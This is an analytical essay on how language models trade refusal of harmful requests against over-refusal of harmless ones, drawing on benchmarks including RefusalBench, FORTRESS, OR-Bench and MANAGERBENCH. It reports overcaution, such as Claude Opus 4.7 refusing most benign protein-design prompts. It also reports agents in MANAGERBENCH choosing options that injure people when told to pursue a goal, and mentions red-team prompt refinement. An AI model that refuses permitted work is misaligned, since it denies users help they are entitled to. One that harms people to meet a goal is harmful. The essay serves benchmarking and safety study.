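Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.032, across 21 open-weight models, between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. If models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, this correlation would be strongly negative. The two researchers conclude that a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts essentially does not predict how it handles harmful requests, and that the two failures are separate. Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both measures, refusing 0.80% of harmless prompts and complying with 0.16% of harmful ones, compared with 11.12% and 0.30% for Llama-3-8B.

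*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot with 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The study gave the robot 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring a sounding emergency alarm or giving a patient medication labeled for someone else. GPT-5.4 rewrote each instruction into a harmless one of similar length and structure, and later judged the models' responses. A response counted as a violation if it broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

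The rank correlation between violations and over-refusal was −0.099 across all 72 models, but it was −0.893 among seven Claude models and −0.821 among seven Gemini models. Within those two families, models that committed fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

All correlations in the table use the same sign convention, so a positive correlation means that models that handle more harmful requests safely also refuse more harmless ones.

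| Study | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | 0.89 |
| Deniz and colleagues | 20 | 0.84 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | 0.03 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, all models | 72 | 0.10 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, Claude only | 7 | 0.89 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, Gemini only | 7 | 0.82 |

### Weak models that fail both ways

Airavata, a small model from India, is much of the reason the correlation is near zero across the 21 open-weight models. It refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. No other model in the comparison refused more than about 11% of the harmless prompts. Unlike the other studies, Al Hasan and Biswas used the Pearson correlation, which a single extreme model can strongly affect because it depends on the rates themselves and not just their order. The correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.40 if Airavata is excluded, or to about 0.31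 if it is kept and the models are compared by rank.

A correlation of 0.31 among 21 models could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish a trade-off. But the data are compatible with a moderate one, and the evidence that the two dimensions are unrelated is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

Airavata's results imply a *d*′ of about 1.4, compared with 5.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B. A model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests this poorly can refuse often and still be unsafe, because many of its refusals are of harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B did even worse in the hospital study. It refused 57.0% of the harmless instructions, the most of any model, but like every other Llama model, it committed violations on more than 60% of the harmful ones. It therefore refused harmless instructions more often than it avoided violations on harmful ones.

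Weak models can reverse the correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas also tested the 21 models on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about social groups. Models that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with more harmful ones, giving a rank correlation of about −0.6 under the table's sign convention. Airavata, Jais and Teuken all did badly on both measures. Most of the other models complied with well under 1% of the harmful prompts, so their ranking on that measure is partly luck, but the result shows how much the correlation can change when only the prompts change.

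### What counts as a safe response

Cui and colleagues treat any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, even if the model corrects the harmful premise and gives no dangerous help. Their measures for harmful and harmless prompts therefore both count refusals, and a general tendency to refuse raises both. Al Hasan and Biswas take prompts from the same benchmark but count only unsafe answers as harmful compliance. A model can do well on their safety measure by answering carefully, without refusing anything, which weakens the link between that measure and refusals of harmless prompts.

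This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Deniz and colleagues also count harmless answers to harmful requests as safe and still found a correlation of 0.836. But the comparison suggests that models can avoid the trade-off by giving better answers. For example, a model asked how to run a scam can explain how to recognize one, which avoids refusing without helping a fraudster.

Disagreement between judges also weakens the measured link. If the two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used are equally noisy, measurement error alone would shrink a true correlation to about 0.6 of its size, which is the square root of the 0.356 correlation between the judges' scores on harmful compliance. A true correlation of 0.89 would then be measured as about 0.53, so this noise can make a trade-off look much weaker but can't reduce a correlation of 0.89 to 0.03.

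### Prompts close to the boundary

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on how suspicious the harmless prompts look. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench but only 9.0% of the full set. With the same harmful prompts, its *d*′, which measures how well it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, is 0.7 for the hard set and 3.4 for the full set. Because *d*′ depends on the prompts as well as the model, values from different benchmarks can't be meaningfully compared.

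Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts based on which ones a group of models refused, which makes those models look worse than others. The group included Claude 3 Opus but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the drop in over-refusal from 91.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore come from this selection rather than from better training.

The selection does not explain the strong correlation, however. For the 20 models with results on all 80,000 prompts, the rank correlation between over-refusal and refusal of harmful prompts is still about 0.88. Easier prompts lowered every model's over-refusal rate without changing the models' order much.

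Models also disagree about which prompts near the boundary are harmless. Cui and colleagues considered Claude 3 Opus for the panel that screened the prompts but rejected it because it called so many of them harmful. It agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts and with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 53%. Some of the refusals that the benchmark counts against Claude therefore reflect a disagreement about harm, and a panel with different members would have given Claude a better score.

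The panel also makes plain mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts it approved, or about 1,400, are actually harmful. Several careful models would refuse these prompts, so they probably make up a larger share of the hard set. Each correct refusal of one is counted as an error, which raises the correlation because both refusal rates then partly measure how often models refuse harmful prompts.

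### Floor effects

Harmless prompts can also be too easy to reveal much difference between models. In the hospital study, the 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused less than 10%. They differed far more on the harmful instructions, with violation rates from 6.3% to 98.1%.

Over-refusal rates this low can hide a trade-off, just as saturated safety scores can. A model that truly refuses 5% of harmless instructions could score anywhere from about 2% to 8% on a sample of 270, so the ranking of most of these models depends heavily on chance. Nakao and Takemoto take the weak correlation as evidence that the safest models don't simply refuse everything. Their data support that conclusion but provide much less evidence about whether those models had to give up some usefulness to become safer.

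Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts only reduced average violations among the 17 least safe models from 90.1% to 84.6%, and it didn't significantly change over-refusal overall. But one model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, while still committing violations on more than 70% of the harmful ones. A change in threshold can't produce that result, because a stricter model should refuse more of both. Signal detection is a useful approximation for most models, but some weak ones react to words like "harmful" in the prompt without connecting them to the request.

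### How pooling families hides a trade-off

Model families differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones (*d*′), so a trade-off within each family can disappear when the families are pooled. In a hypothetical example, families A, B and C have *d*′ values of 1, 2 and 3, and each includes a lenient, a medium and a strict model.

| Family | Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
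|---|---|---|---|
| A | lenient | 50% | 16% |
| A | medium | 58% | 21% |
| A | strict | 69% | 31% |
| B | lenient | 62% | 4% |
| B | medium | 76% | 10% |
| B | strict | 90% | 24% |
| C | lenient | 73% | 1% |
| C | medium | 84% | 2% |
| C | strict | 98% | 18% |

Within each family, models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, so each family has a rank correlation of +1. Across all nine models, the squared differences between the two ranks add up to 120, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 120)/(9 × 80) = 0. Differences between families offset the trade-off within each one. On average, family C refuses 85% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, while family A refuses 59% and 23%, so C does better on both measures.

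The same theory predicts when pooled data will show a trade-off. Write *c* for the distance between a model's threshold and the midpoint *d*′/2, and suppose that *c* is unrelated to *d*′. After converting both refusal rates with *z*, the correlation between them is

(var(*c*) − var(*d*′)/4) / (var(*c*) + var(*d*′)/4),

where var is the variance across models. If the models differ only in their thresholds, the correlation is +1. If they differ only in discrimination, it is −1. It is 0 when the variance of *c* is a quarter of the variance of *d*′, and it reaches 0.89 when the variance of *c* is about four times as large as that of *d*′.

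The studies may conflict because they tested different kinds of models. The well-known models in OR-Bench had widely different refusal thresholds, from Claude 2.1, which refused almost everything, to Mistral's models, which answered most of the prompts. The open-weight audit and the hospital study included many small or specialized models, which varied much more in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. In the hospital study, average violation rates ranged from 13.5% for the Claude family to 80.7% for Llama, a gap far too large for a trade-off with over-refusal to explain.

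The results within the Claude and Gemini families match the invented case, but they are less certain than they look. With seven models, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.98, and one of 0.82 has an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.97. Nakao and Takemoto also examined families separately only after noticing that a few models refused unusually often, and they report these correlations for only two families. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than earlier Claude models. In the Gemini family, the older models refused more, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 46.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 34.4%. Google's later models refused much less but had more violations.

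A buyer who compares model families can therefore often find a model that refuses more harmful requests than another and fewer harmless ones. A developer who only makes an existing model stricter should expect more complaints from users with harmless requests. Some developers may be able to make models safe without over-refusal, despite the strong correlations in OR-Bench and SSP-Bench, but the weak correlations in the other studies don't show that a developer can move the refusal threshold without increasing over-refusal.

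### The same choice for agents

An agent can be overcautious without refusing anything, by choosing a safe action when a slightly destructive one would be reasonable. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests this by making models act as managers. In each scenario the model has a goal, such as increasing a farm's yield, and must choose between two options. One achieves the goal but harms people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and the other harms nobody but gives worse results.

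In a matching set of scenarios, the option that achieves the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, which a sensible manager would accept. The main test has 1,428 scenarios with harm to people and 1,012 with harm to objects, and 25 people rated scenarios to check that the harms were real and the situations plausible. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction: "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters."

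| Model | Avoided harm to people | Accepted damage to objects | Avoided harm to people, with added instruction | Accepted damage to objects, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% | 1.1% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 97.4% | 1.1% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 9.5% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87.5% | 44.1% | 76.4% | 58.8% |
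| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 89.6% | 9.9% |

Without the added instruction, the models that protected people most also avoided damaging furniture most. When two further settings are included, GPT-5 with low reasoning and Gemini with limited thinking, the rank correlation between protecting people and protecting objects is about 0.93. Eight settings of six models are a small sample, and the test doesn't allow the creative compromises a real manager would look for. But the pattern is as clear as the one in OR-Bench, and it comes from choices between actions instead of refusals.

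The added instruction worked much like a change of threshold for GPT-5. The model chose to protect people less often and to damage objects more often, while its *d*′ fell only from 1.0 to 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro began choosing the goal almost every time in both kinds of scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse on both measures, choosing the safe option about 90% of the time whether people or furniture were at risk.

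More reasoning may help models distinguish harm to people from damage to objects. With no limit on its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm to people in 56.0% of scenarios, up from 34.3% with the limit, and accepted damage to objects in 84.6%, up from 48.4%. Some of that gain arose because the limited version often failed to answer in the required format, which Simhi and colleagues counted as wrong on both measures. GPT-5 did not have this formatting problem, and more reasoning barely changed its results.

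Simhi and colleagues also asked the models to rate which option was more harmful to people, on a scale where 1 means the option that achieves the goal is much worse and 4 is neutral. Human raters averaged 2.1 for scenarios with harm to people and 4.0 for those with harm to objects. Qwen3-8B distinguished the two more sharply, averaging 1.1 and 4.2, but still chose the harmful option in more than 90% of cases, so its developers would need to change how it acts on a distinction it already makes. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.0 and 3.6, the smallest gap of any model, so it may avoid damaging furniture partly because it doesn't distinguish much between the two kinds of harm.

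## Drawing the frontier and finding the dominated models

Anyone with a table of scores can find the frontier by sorting the models once and going down the list. Judging whether the frontier means much is harder, because a few prompts, a different safety measure or one more axis can change which models are on it.

### The procedure

1. Decide for each measure whether high or low is better.
2. Sort the models from best to worst on one measure. If two models tie, put the one that does better on the other measure first.
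3. Go down the list. Keep the first model, and then every model that beats the best score so far on the other measure. Also keep any model with exactly the same two scores as one already kept.
4. For each model left out, note the last model kept before it. That model dominates it, and others may too.
5. Compare the number of models kept with what chance would produce, and check whether the gaps between models exceed sampling error.

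### FORTRESS, with four models and with 26

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 500 disguised harmful requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, and on 500 harmless requests about the same topics. For each harmful request, its red team (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer gives real help. Three AI judges voted on each question, and a model's risk score is the average percentage of questions that got a majority "yes". Lower is better for both the risk score and the over-refusal rate, which is the percentage of harmless requests a model refuses.

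The paper's abstract gives the scores of four models.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06% |

Each model refuses fewer harmless requests than the one above it, so the procedure keeps all four. (The 0.06% is apparently a misprint for the 0.60% in the paper's tables, but this doesn't affect the result.) Keeping all four is no evidence that a trade-off exists, because Knight and colleagues picked these models to illustrate different trade-offs. It would be some evidence if they had picked the models at random. In that case, all four would be undominated only one time in 24 if risk and over-refusal were unrelated.

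Among all 26 models, seven are undominated. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking dominates o1. Four models dominate Gemini 2.5 Pro, including an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard has results for the same 26 models on a larger set of about 1,010 harmful requests, which includes the original 500. The table shows every model on the frontier in at least one of the two versions, with its risk score followed by its over-refusal rate.

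| Model | Paper | Leaderboard | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09, 21.80% | 12.96, 21.07% | both |
| o3 | 17.20, 7.80% | 16.01, 7.42% | both |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.57, 4.00% | 18.06, 5.24% | both |
| o1 | 21.69, 5.20% | 19.38, 5.05% | leaderboard only |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.91, 4.20% | 24.37, 5.04% | leaderboard only |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 26.45, 1.70% | 24.76, 1.89% | both |
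| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98, 1.20% | 44.18, 1.09% | both |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57, 1.00% | 56.43, 1.19% | paper only |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05, 0.60% | 74.39, 0.49% | both |

Claude Sonnet 4 is on the leaderboard's frontier only because its over-refusal rate is 0.01 points below o1's, and a single refusal would change the rate by more than that.

If the two measures were unrelated, a frontier drawn from 26 models would have about 3.9 models on average. The paper's frontier has seven, and seven or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The rank correlation of −0.72 between risk and over-refusal is stronger evidence of a trade-off because it uses all 26 models. Models with lower risk tend to refuse more harmless requests, as in OR-Bench and SSP-Bench.

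Some gains in safety along this frontier add much more over-refusal than others. In the paper's scores, Claude Opus 4 with thinking is 52 points lower on risk than DeepSeek R1 and only 1.1 points higher on over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is another 12 points lower on risk than Claude Opus 4, but 20 points higher on over-refusal. Most buyers would choose Claude Opus 4 or a model near it on the frontier unless they cared very little about over-refusal.

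The way the researchers wrote the prompts may also have affected the frontier. Their red team refined the harmful requests by trying them on existing models, which makes those models look worse than models it didn't attack. To limit this, the team divided its attempts almost equally among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and all other developers. It couldn't attack the Claude 4 models, which came out after the prompts were finished, and it didn't use Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B or DeepSeek R1. At least five of the seven models on the paper's frontier therefore had the advantage that the prompts weren't refined on them. *ROK-FORTRESS* contains a similar warning about its rankings of Korean models, because its red team refined the prompts mostly on American ones.

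The leaderboard also has risk scores for newer models, four of which have lower scores than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any of these four would dominate Claude 3.5 Sonnet unless the newer model refuses more than 21% of harmless requests. But Scale AI gives over-refusal rates only for the original 26 models, so nobody can draw the current frontier from its leaderboard.

### RefusalBench and Youden's J

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested how models handle requests for help with protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in a set describe the same task in similar terms, but each concerns a different protein:

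- **Benign:** a human protein with no known security concerns.
- **Borderline:** a protein from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or is a priority for the World Health Organization.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

If a model refuses more dual-use prompts than benign ones, the cause should be the protein, since the task is the same. The researchers checked that prompts in the three groups were similar in length and that no group had its own technical vocabulary.

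A separate set of 15 prompts asks for help with something clearly harmful and has no medical or defensive purpose. The researchers put every prompt to each model five times. They summarize the results with Youden's J, a measure of discrimination that is simpler than *d*′:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for one that refuses both kinds at the same rate.

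The *RefusalBench* page from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the researchers' employer, covers 22 models, and the table shows 13 of them. The page lists each model's J and benign refusal rate, which add up to the share of dangerous prompts the model refused. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share is 0.92 + 0.04 = 0.96.

| Model | Benign refused | J | Dangerous refused | Dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
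| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 0.97 | 100% | 82% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0% | 0.93 | 93% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 0.92 | 96% | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0% | 0.89 | 89% | 7% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0.73 | 73% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 0.68 | 100% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6% | 0.66 | 72% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0% | 0.45 | 45% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 0.42 | 100% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0.14 | 14% | 0% |
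| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 0.09 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4% | 0.06 | 10% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.01 | 1% | 0% |

Nemotron 3 Ultra comes first when the models are sorted from fewest to most benign refusals, with ties broken by dangerous refusals. The only other model the procedure keeps is Grok 4.20, which refuses 100% of dangerous prompts, so no later model can refuse more. Kimi K2.6 also refuses 100% of dangerous prompts, but it refuses nearly all the benign ones too.

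The model with the highest J is always on the frontier, but J is a poor way to rank the rest because it weights the two kinds of error equally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.7 have almost the same J, yet Claude refuses every dangerous prompt and a third of the benign ones, while MiniMax answers more than a quarter of the dangerous prompts and refuses few benign ones. Other weighted scores have the same problem. LatchBio, a biology software company, ranks Grok 4.6 first on a benchmark of biology tasks for agents, using a weighted sum of hazardous tasks refused and routine tasks completed, but a buyer with different weights might prefer another model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that many of the 16 set-ups in the benchmark's original results refused routine work at least as often as tasks with a hidden hazard, which would make their J zero or negative.

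On RefusalBench, models that refuse almost no benign prompts tend to miss some dangerous ones. Nine of the 22 models have a benign refusal rate that rounds to 0%, eight refuse all the dangerous prompts, and no model does both. If the two measures were unrelated, the probability of no overlap would be only 0.4%, or about 4% if the five Claude models among the eight are counted as one. Only two models are undominated, fewer than the 3.7 expected by chance, but this is weak evidence against a trade-off because the expected number assumes no ties and RefusalBench has many. The trade-off on the frontier itself is small, since going from Nemotron 3 Ultra to Grok 4.20 raises the refusal rate by seven points on dangerous prompts and three points on benign ones.

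When many models tie, a better baseline comes from shuffling one column of scores among the models a few thousand times and redoing the calculation each time.

### Whether refusing dual-use research is a success

If the safety measure is refusal of dual-use prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 joins Grok 4.20 and Nemotron 3 Ultra on the frontier, because it refuses all of those prompts and Grok refuses only 82%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also refuse all of them but narrowly miss the frontier because, in about 235 trials with benign prompts, each refused one or two more times than Sonnet 4.6.

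Weidener and colleagues use dual-use refusals in their main version of J because they consider it harder, and more relevant to biosecurity, to tell apart prompts that differ only in the protein. On this version, J falls from 0.92 to 0.13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.97 to 0.79 for Grok 4.20.

However, some refusals of dual-use prompts probably shouldn't count as successes, because the prompts describe legitimate research, and work on a dangerous pathogen may be the only way to make a drug against it. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge whether each refusal was warranted, which nobody has done.

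The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio says the right response to some biology prompts depends on who is asking. Its benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), sorts 542 prompts into three groups. According to *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models should refuse 249 prompts for everyone, refuse 149 dual-use prompts for the public but answer them for verified researchers, and always answer the other 144. The published scores are for general users, so a dual-use refusal counts in a model's favor, though a laboratory with verified access would want to count it against the model.

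| What the buyer wants | Models on RefusalBench's frontier |
|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous prompts, answer benign ones | Grok 4.20, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Refuse dual-use prompts, answer benign ones | Grok 4.20, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Refuse dangerous prompts, answer dual-use ones | Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Nemotron 3 Super, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek R1 |

Even the last row is too simple, because a model can avoid refusing without being much help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts, but it left out important parts of most of its answers and gave a full answer just 16.2% of the time, the same rate as Grok 4.20. Grok would therefore dominate Gemini for a laboratory that needs complete answers.

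The choice of harmless prompts also affects the refusal rate, as it does in OR-Bench. GPT-5.5 refuses 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, which ask for detailed design work, but about 2% or less of BioTIER's, which are mostly shorter and more conceptual. Both figures are valid, but RefusalBench's is more relevant to a protein designer.

### Sampling error

Grok 4.20 refused the dangerous prompts in all 75 trials, and Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for its true refusal rate. That interval would be right for 75 different prompts, but there were only 15, each repeated five times. If a model refuses a prompt once, it will probably refuse it again, so the repeats add little information about how it would handle new prompts. The effective number of trials is

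75 / (1 + 4*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between repeats of the same prompt. If *r* is 0, all 75 trials count, and if it is 1, only 15 do. In the latter case the interval runs from 79.6% to 100%, so the eight models that refused every time could still differ by up to 20 points.

Some models are dominated by tiny margins. Grok 4.20 dominates Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini refused nine benign trials to Grok's seven and failed to refuse three dangerous trials, which could all have been repeats of one prompt. Nemotron 3 Ultra's position is also uncertain. Its 0% refusal rate on benign prompts is rounded, and if it refused even one of its 235 benign trials, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which refused none, would join the frontier. Nemotron's answers to the benign prompts were also graded by different judges from those who graded most of the other models.

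FORTRESS has far more prompts, but many of the gaps between models on its leaderboard are still within the margin of error. Only eight of the 18 dominated models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, are worse than some other model on both measures by more than that margin. The other ten may appear dominated only by chance.

Results for each prompt would give a sharper test, because all the models answer the same prompts. In the FORTRESS paper, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking refused 20 harmless requests and o1 refused 26. If Claude's 20 were all among o1's 26, the models disagreed on only six requests, and o1 refused all six. That would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the models refused entirely different requests, a split as uneven as 26 to 20 would happen by chance nearly half the time.

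A score of zero also has a margin of error. Al Hasan and Biswas report harmful compliance of 0.00% ± 0.00 for several models on OR-Bench. The margin is zero because the usual formula gives zero when the observed rate is zero. When a model has no failures in *n* prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is nearly 0.5% for the roughly 650 harmful prompts they used.

Noise also makes the models on the frontier look better than they are. Suppose 20 models all truly refuse 5% of harmless requests. On a test with 500 such requests, the luckiest model will probably score a little over 3%, which makes it more likely to be placed on the frontier even though it is no better than the others. On new prompts, its score would probably rise to about 5%. Researchers can correct for this by finding the frontier with half the prompts and reporting the models' scores on the other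 half.

Analysts can also measure how secure each model's place on the frontier is. They draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, and redo the procedure. They repeat this a thousand times and report how often each model was on the frontier. For RefusalBench, each draw should take a whole set of three prompts with all of its repeats, because otherwise the calculation would treat the repeats as independent.

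None of this covers changes in a model's behavior over time, so a frontier should state when its models were tested. Marshall and colleagues tested four models on BioTIER and ran the same prompts again only weeks later, in July 2026. On prompts that general users should not get answers to, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, reversing their order. These shifts are much too large to be sampling error, and the researchers found that Google had added a filter outside the model.

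A different system prompt can have an even larger effect. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models. The overall refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one prompt told the models to refuse when in doubt. Grok 4.20 and Nemotron 3 Ultra weren't among the five, so nobody knows whether they would stay on the frontier with other prompts.

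### Adding more axes

A buyer may also care about price, speed or general capability, and each measure added to the comparison makes it harder for one model to dominate another, because a single weakness is enough to prevent it. Without ties, adding a measure can put new models on the frontier but can never remove one. For 22 models and unrelated measures, the expected number of undominated models is:

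| Measures | Undominated models expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 11.7 |

With four unrelated measures, more than half of the models would be on the frontier by chance. A developer whose model looks dominated can therefore nearly always find another measure that, when added, puts it on the frontier.

Adding a measure enlarges the frontier less if the new measure is closely related to the old ones. Suppose a buyer who already looks at dangerous and benign refusals in RefusalBench adds refusal of dual-use prompts and counts those refusals as good. The frontier grows only from two models to three, because the models that refuse the most dual-use prompts mostly refuse the dangerous ones too. If the buyer counts dual-use refusals as bad, the frontier grows to six: Grok 4.20, both Nemotron models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 refuses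 only 14% of the dangerous prompts, but no other model dominates it, because it refuses none of the dual-use ones. A buyer can exclude such models by setting a minimum, such as refusing 90% of dangerous prompts, before looking for the frontier.

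## Why developers release models that look dominated

Developers regularly release models that look dominated, even though they gain little from releasing a model that is worse than one buyers can already get. Some of these models do better on a measure the comparison leaves out, such as price. Some have stricter safeguards because they could do more damage. A model can also look worse because the test covers one narrow subject, because a better rival came out later, or because its developer did a poor job. These explanations lead to different predictions, and public data can often show which one fits.

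### Claude Opus 4.7 and the models around it

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 looks worse than the model it replaced. The table shows the Opus models' refusal rates on RefusalBench, which tests models with requests for help with protein design.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
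| Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 dominates Opus 4.7 on refusals of dangerous and benign prompts. Applied Scientific Intelligence compared the two models prompt by prompt, using each model's most common response over five trials. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about one in four million.

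The researchers call Opus 4.7 a regression and not a safety improvement. That is right for these prompts, but the test could not show an improvement because Opus 4.6 already refused every dangerous and dual-use prompt. RefusalBench also doesn't include jailbreak attempts, so it would miss any gain in resistance to them. Opus 4.7 ranked safest among models from eight developers on the Center for AI Safety's risk index, although much of its lead came from refusing virology questions.

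A model that looks dominated may be more capable at some tasks. Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering and at understanding images, though worse at finding several facts in a long text, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. A programmer therefore has a reason to choose Opus 4.7, but a protein designer probably doesn't, because it answers only 23% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.6 answers 67%. Even if every answer from Opus 4.7 were good, Opus 4.6 would be just as useful to the designer if 35% of its answers were good.

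The next release suggests that some of the extra refusals were unnecessary. Opus 4.8's refusal rate on benign prompts is 20 percentage points lower than Opus 4.7's, and it still refuses all the dangerous ones. Applied Scientific Intelligence warns on its leaderboard that two of the three judges had changed by the time it tested Opus 4.8. But the original judges seldom disagreed about whether a response was a refusal, so the new judges probably don't explain a drop this large.

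### Whether a filter or the model refuses

A developer can loosen a filter around a model without retraining the model, so it matters whether the filter or the model is refusing. RefusalBench's judges chose from 16 possible reasons for each refusal, and they labeled 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models (99.8%) "safety policy". The researchers take this as a sign that a few standard refusals were used for many different prompts. They attribute the result to the whole system that answers the user, including any filter, rather than to the model alone.

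The code is weaker evidence than the 99.8% figure suggests. It came from the benchmark, not Anthropic, and was also the most common reason recorded for refusals by other developers' models. The benchmark assigns it automatically when a provider's filter blocks a request, but judges can also assign it when a model itself cites a policy, so the code doesn't show whether the filter or the model refused.

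Two other results are more informative. On the 15 clearly dangerous prompts, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a content-filter block. The researchers also tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of requests, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce the same result.

By contrast, both models refused many of the benign requests under every system prompt tested. Sonnet 4.6 refused 42% to 62% of them, depending on the prompt, and Opus 4.7 refused 83% to 100%. Some of these refusals may therefore come from the model itself. Opus 4.7 looks dominated because of its refusals of benign requests.

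Newer releases allow a cleaner test of how much safeguards add to refusals. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and offers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Testers could give both versions the same prompts and compare how often each refuses. Anthropic also announced that its API would return a reason for each request that Fable 5's safeguards flag, as thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Testers could then directly count the refusals that come from those safeguards.

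### Stricter safeguards on a more dangerous model

If a model refuses more requests than its predecessor because it is more dangerous, it should perform better on dangerous tasks when testers turn off its safeguards, and the extra refusals should involve those tasks.

Anthropic's cybersecurity results fit this explanation. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. With safeguards, the two were about equal, so a plot of the public versions would show almost none of the gain. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" because the model's cyber capabilities had increased, and that its filters will block some harmless work as a result. These filters are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

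There is much less evidence for Opus 4.7, which launched under the same formal safety standard as Opus 4.6. Its new refusals do concern design work. Of the 21 new refusals of benign prompts, eight were about designing proteins that bind to a target. Across the four Claude models in the study, refusal rates for benign prompts ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for making a protein more stable, with 84% for designing an enzyme. The order of tasks by refusal rate closely matched (correlation 0.98) a ranking, made before the test, of how directly someone could act on the answer.

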